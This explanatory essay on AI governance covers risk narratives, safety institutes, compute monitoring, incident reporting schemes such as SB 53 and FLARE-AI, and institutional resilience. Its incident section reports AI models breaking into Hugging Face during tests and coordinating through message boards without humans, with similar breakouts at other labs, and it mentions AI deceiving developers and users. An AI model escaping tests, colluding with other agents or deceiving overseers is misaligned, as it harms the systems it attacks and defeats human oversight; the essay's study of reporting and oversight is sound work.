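Headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people less worried about AI's present harms in online survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments tested a common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but present harms remained the greater concern.

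The experiments had a large sample of 10,800 people. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes referred to the catastrophic risks as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had would probably have favoured the opposite result. The experiments are good evidence that a warning about extinction does not make people forget about discrimination. But a person can report worrying about both in a questionnaire, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has less to spend on one if it spends more on the other.

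Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also studied opinion and reached a compatible conclusion. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who mainly fear a catastrophe may gain support by talking about nearer harms.

There is much less evidence on whether the two approaches compete for money. When Lazar and Nelson wrote, Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and companies were cutting their trust and safety teams. Those cuts may have had nothing to do with safety research, since companies also cut staff to save money. A better test would be to track several companies for a few years and see whether trust and safety budgets shrank most where safety research budgets grew fastest. Companies rarely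 publish figures detailed enough for this.

Government institutes provide clearer evidence of a trade-off, because ministers announced what they were dropping. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and added a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would assess foreign AI systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation.

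Britain kept fraud and child abuse, which police and security services handle, and dropped discrimination, which mostly concerns equality law, so it did not simply exchange present harms for distant ones. Brian Chen, who later co-wrote the explainer for policymakers with Metcalf, had worried about the word "safety" two years earlier in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). He noted that Vice President Kamala Harris had defined it to include threats to individuals and communities, but that her speech still tied policy to "safe AI". The later changes suggest that a broad definition does little to protect work on discrimination once a government no longer wants to fund it.

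### Watching developers without watching everyone

A government that wants to detect secret training runs has to learn something about who uses large numbers of chips, and most of these users are doing nothing wrong. It can limit the intrusion by having cloud companies report only customers whose total computing use is very large. A university group that rents 64 H100 chips for a week would use about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.15% of the EU's threshold, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. If companies reported only customers who exceed a tenth of the threshold, officials would not learn about the group.

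A developer could get around this by dividing a run among twenty accounts, each using 5% of the threshold. To catch it, cloud companies would have to compare payment details, timing and network traffic across accounts, which would mean scrutinizing many lawful customers. If better training methods reduce the compute needed for dangerous models, and regulators lower the reporting threshold tenfold in response, more universities and small companies will also come under observation.

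Engineers can design a system that reveals only a total, but they cannot decide when an official may see more. A legislature could require a warrant for any further access and have an independent body check every search. Without such limits, a reporting system built for a few frontier developers could become a general record of who computes what.

Conversation logs cause a similar problem. They contain much of the evidence an investigator needs, but at the benefits office they would also contain people's incomes, illnesses and family troubles. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) warns that replacing names with codes or combining records may not be enough, since attackers can sometimes recover the sensitive information. The office could delete most conversations after a fixed period and keep only those someone has disputed, but it would then lose evidence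 of mistakes that nobody had noticed yet.

Giving outside researchers copies of a model makes it easier to find problems but raises the risk that the weights will leak. If a developer gives copies to 20 teams, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting the teams run experiments there. But the developer can then see what the teams are looking for and end their access if it dislikes the results. A trusted third party could host the model instead, though it would need security as good as the developer's.

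### Data centres have neighbours

Researchers who study compute see data centres as convenient points of control, because a few large sites hold many of the chips. Residents of many American towns have different concerns, and have opposed new data centres because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

A perfect meter for training compute would not resolve these complaints, because a data centre can report every operation correctly and still raise its neighbours' bills. A town that rejects a data centre also gains no influence over the models that a company trains elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, companies may spread their chips among smaller sites, which satellites are more likely to miss, or build in countries where officials can inspect less.

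Local politics can also help people who monitor compute. The permits that helped Epoch AI find large data centres exist because communities want a say in what companies build. A town could require an applicant to publish the site's expected power and water use and update the figures every year. Residents would learn how much the site would draw from local supplies, and outside researchers could estimate how many chips it held.

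### Rules on use need records, and records need institutions

The laws in New York City and Colorado apply only if a program's output carries enough weight in a decision. Employers now largely judge that weight for themselves, but software could measure it. A hiring program could hide its score from recruiters for a random tenth of applicants and record the decisions. If recruiters interviewed 25% of low-scoring applicants when they could not see the score and only 5% when they could, the employer could hardly argue that the score was a minor factor.

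The experiment is simple to program, but an employer has no reason to run it voluntarily if the result might bring the employer under the law. Someone has to require the experiment, inspect the records and hear the employer's objections. California has begun to create organisations for this kind of work. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent bodies that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor has ordered state agencies to speed up both.

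### What happens when something goes wrong

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much can depend on outsiders. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Fortune (2026) reported that the models worked together through message boards without human involvement. About 1,200 AI agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

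A California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none triggered the law. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, blamed the governor for vetoing his earlier, broader bill.

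Reporting schemes differ in whether they count near misses. FLARE-AI, the last entry in this table, is a voluntary system that researchers released in July 2026.

| Scheme | Who reports | Does an event count if nobody was harmed? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier | No | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
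| California SB 53 | Frontier developers must; members of the public may | Only if a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke this, and catastrophic risk clearly rises | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Yes | None |

Most countries have even less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and confirmed 78 cases where a provision was missing. Australia and Britain each had more than 40 provisions on AI governance, but only two on serious incidents.

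Other industries learn a lot from near misses. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of aviation incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots can describe their mistakes to an agency that has no power over their licences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives this arrangement as a precedent. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

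### How to report a flaw

People who discover a flaw in an AI system often don't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), an attack on one model often works on others, so a conscientious researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations, and filling in their forms could take a day or more.

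The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are required, but people who know more can fill in up to 30.

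The program then turns the answers into a standard file that other software can read, and suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should receive it. The person reporting the flaw chooses among them. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store the report, because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. It doesn't accept abuse images and directs people to the authorities instead.

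Suppose the benefits office's chatbot wrongly tells self-employed people that they don't qualify. The logs show a polite answer and no complaint, so no automatic alarm goes off. An adviser at a free legal clinic notices the problem when a third client comes in with the same story. This is a fairly common way to find a fault. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

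The adviser answers yes to the question about harm and no to the other two, so the form leaves out the questions about attackers. She can describe what happened to her clients, but she doesn't know which version of the model they used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version, the product through which a user reached the model, and the user's location. The office could solve this by showing a reference number with every conversation, which its staff could use to find the technical details.

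Next, the office has to preserve the conversations, the model version and chatbot instructions in use on those dates, and a record of who changed the instructions and who approved the change. An engineer can then repeat the clients' questions with and without the office's instructions. If the model gives the wrong answer both times, the fault is probably in the model, and other offices that use the model need a warning. If it gives the wrong answer only with the instructions, the office probably caused the mistake.

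Correcting the chatbot helps the next claimant but not the people who have already given up. To help them, the office has to search its logs for similar questions, contact the people who asked them and pay what it owes. It may be reluctant because every person it finds costs money. A legal duty to search would therefore matter as much as the logs, and claimants would need a tribunal that could order payment. A few months later, an inspector could ask the chatbot the same question and check how many of the affected people had been paid.

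FLARE-AI covers only part of this process, mainly writing the report and sending it to the right places. It launched as a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations. It has strong technical support, including from Carnegie Mellon University's software engineering institute, which helped build it. But Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner. They also describe it as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, and nobody who receives a report has to act on it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting of all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest.

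Mandatory reporting on that scale would need many staff. If a billion people use AI and one in a million reports a problem each day, an agency receives 1,000 reports a day. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take about 42 full-time employees, and investigating them would take more. Software could group duplicates and put the most urgent reports first, but a person should check samples of what it ranks last, or the agency could repeatedly miss the same kind of harm.

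### Can institutions adapt in time?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want much broader changes to institutions, and making models behave well is only one part of their plan. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their approach builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compared AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and should become central.

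Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain their position. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years, whatever AI does for drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the delay but want to ask whether drug testing could be made faster without losing its value. They criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove all such obstacles.

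Some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could make progress much faster. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers by leading AI agents. The researchers infer that the agents cannot yet do open-ended research, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The repeated tests will matter more than the first result, because a few rejected papers are weak evidence of what the next models will do.

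Slow organisations do not always make AI safer, because they may adopt a tool quickly but be slow to protect themselves against its failures. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that this is happening in American critical infrastructure, where AI is becoming part of core operations faster than operators can guard against the risks. A water company could install an AI control system in a few months and still have nobody on the night shift who knows how to run the plant without it.

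People who expect faster or more severe dangers doubt that institutions can keep up. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (2026), Gabe and Shimi argue that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, though they are not responding directly to Kapoor and colleagues. In their view, destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, so each invention brings a dangerous period before laws and customs catch up. They fear that AI could cause human extinction, from which no institution could recover.

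Prospect magazine contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who worries that AI systems already deceive their users. Deception would be a particular problem for resilience, because people cannot report or repair a failure they haven't noticed. At Hugging Face, an outside company noticed the intrusion and stopped it, but a more capable model might leave no signs that an outsider could recognise.

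The two sides agree that institutions change slowly but disagree about whom this slows down. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system, train its staff and change its procedures. An attacker who downloads a model needs no approval and can start the same day. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for AI's effects on ordinary work than for deliberate attacks, though they expect capable models to remain widely available, which is partly why they want resilience.

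The state's audit of the failures of New York City's hiring law came out 29 months after enforcement began, which gives some idea of how long institutions need. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 14, even at the lowest estimate Barnett cites, a threefold improvement each year. A city can still repair a badly enforced hiring law after that long, but a defence against a new biological weapon has to be ready before somebody uses the weapon.
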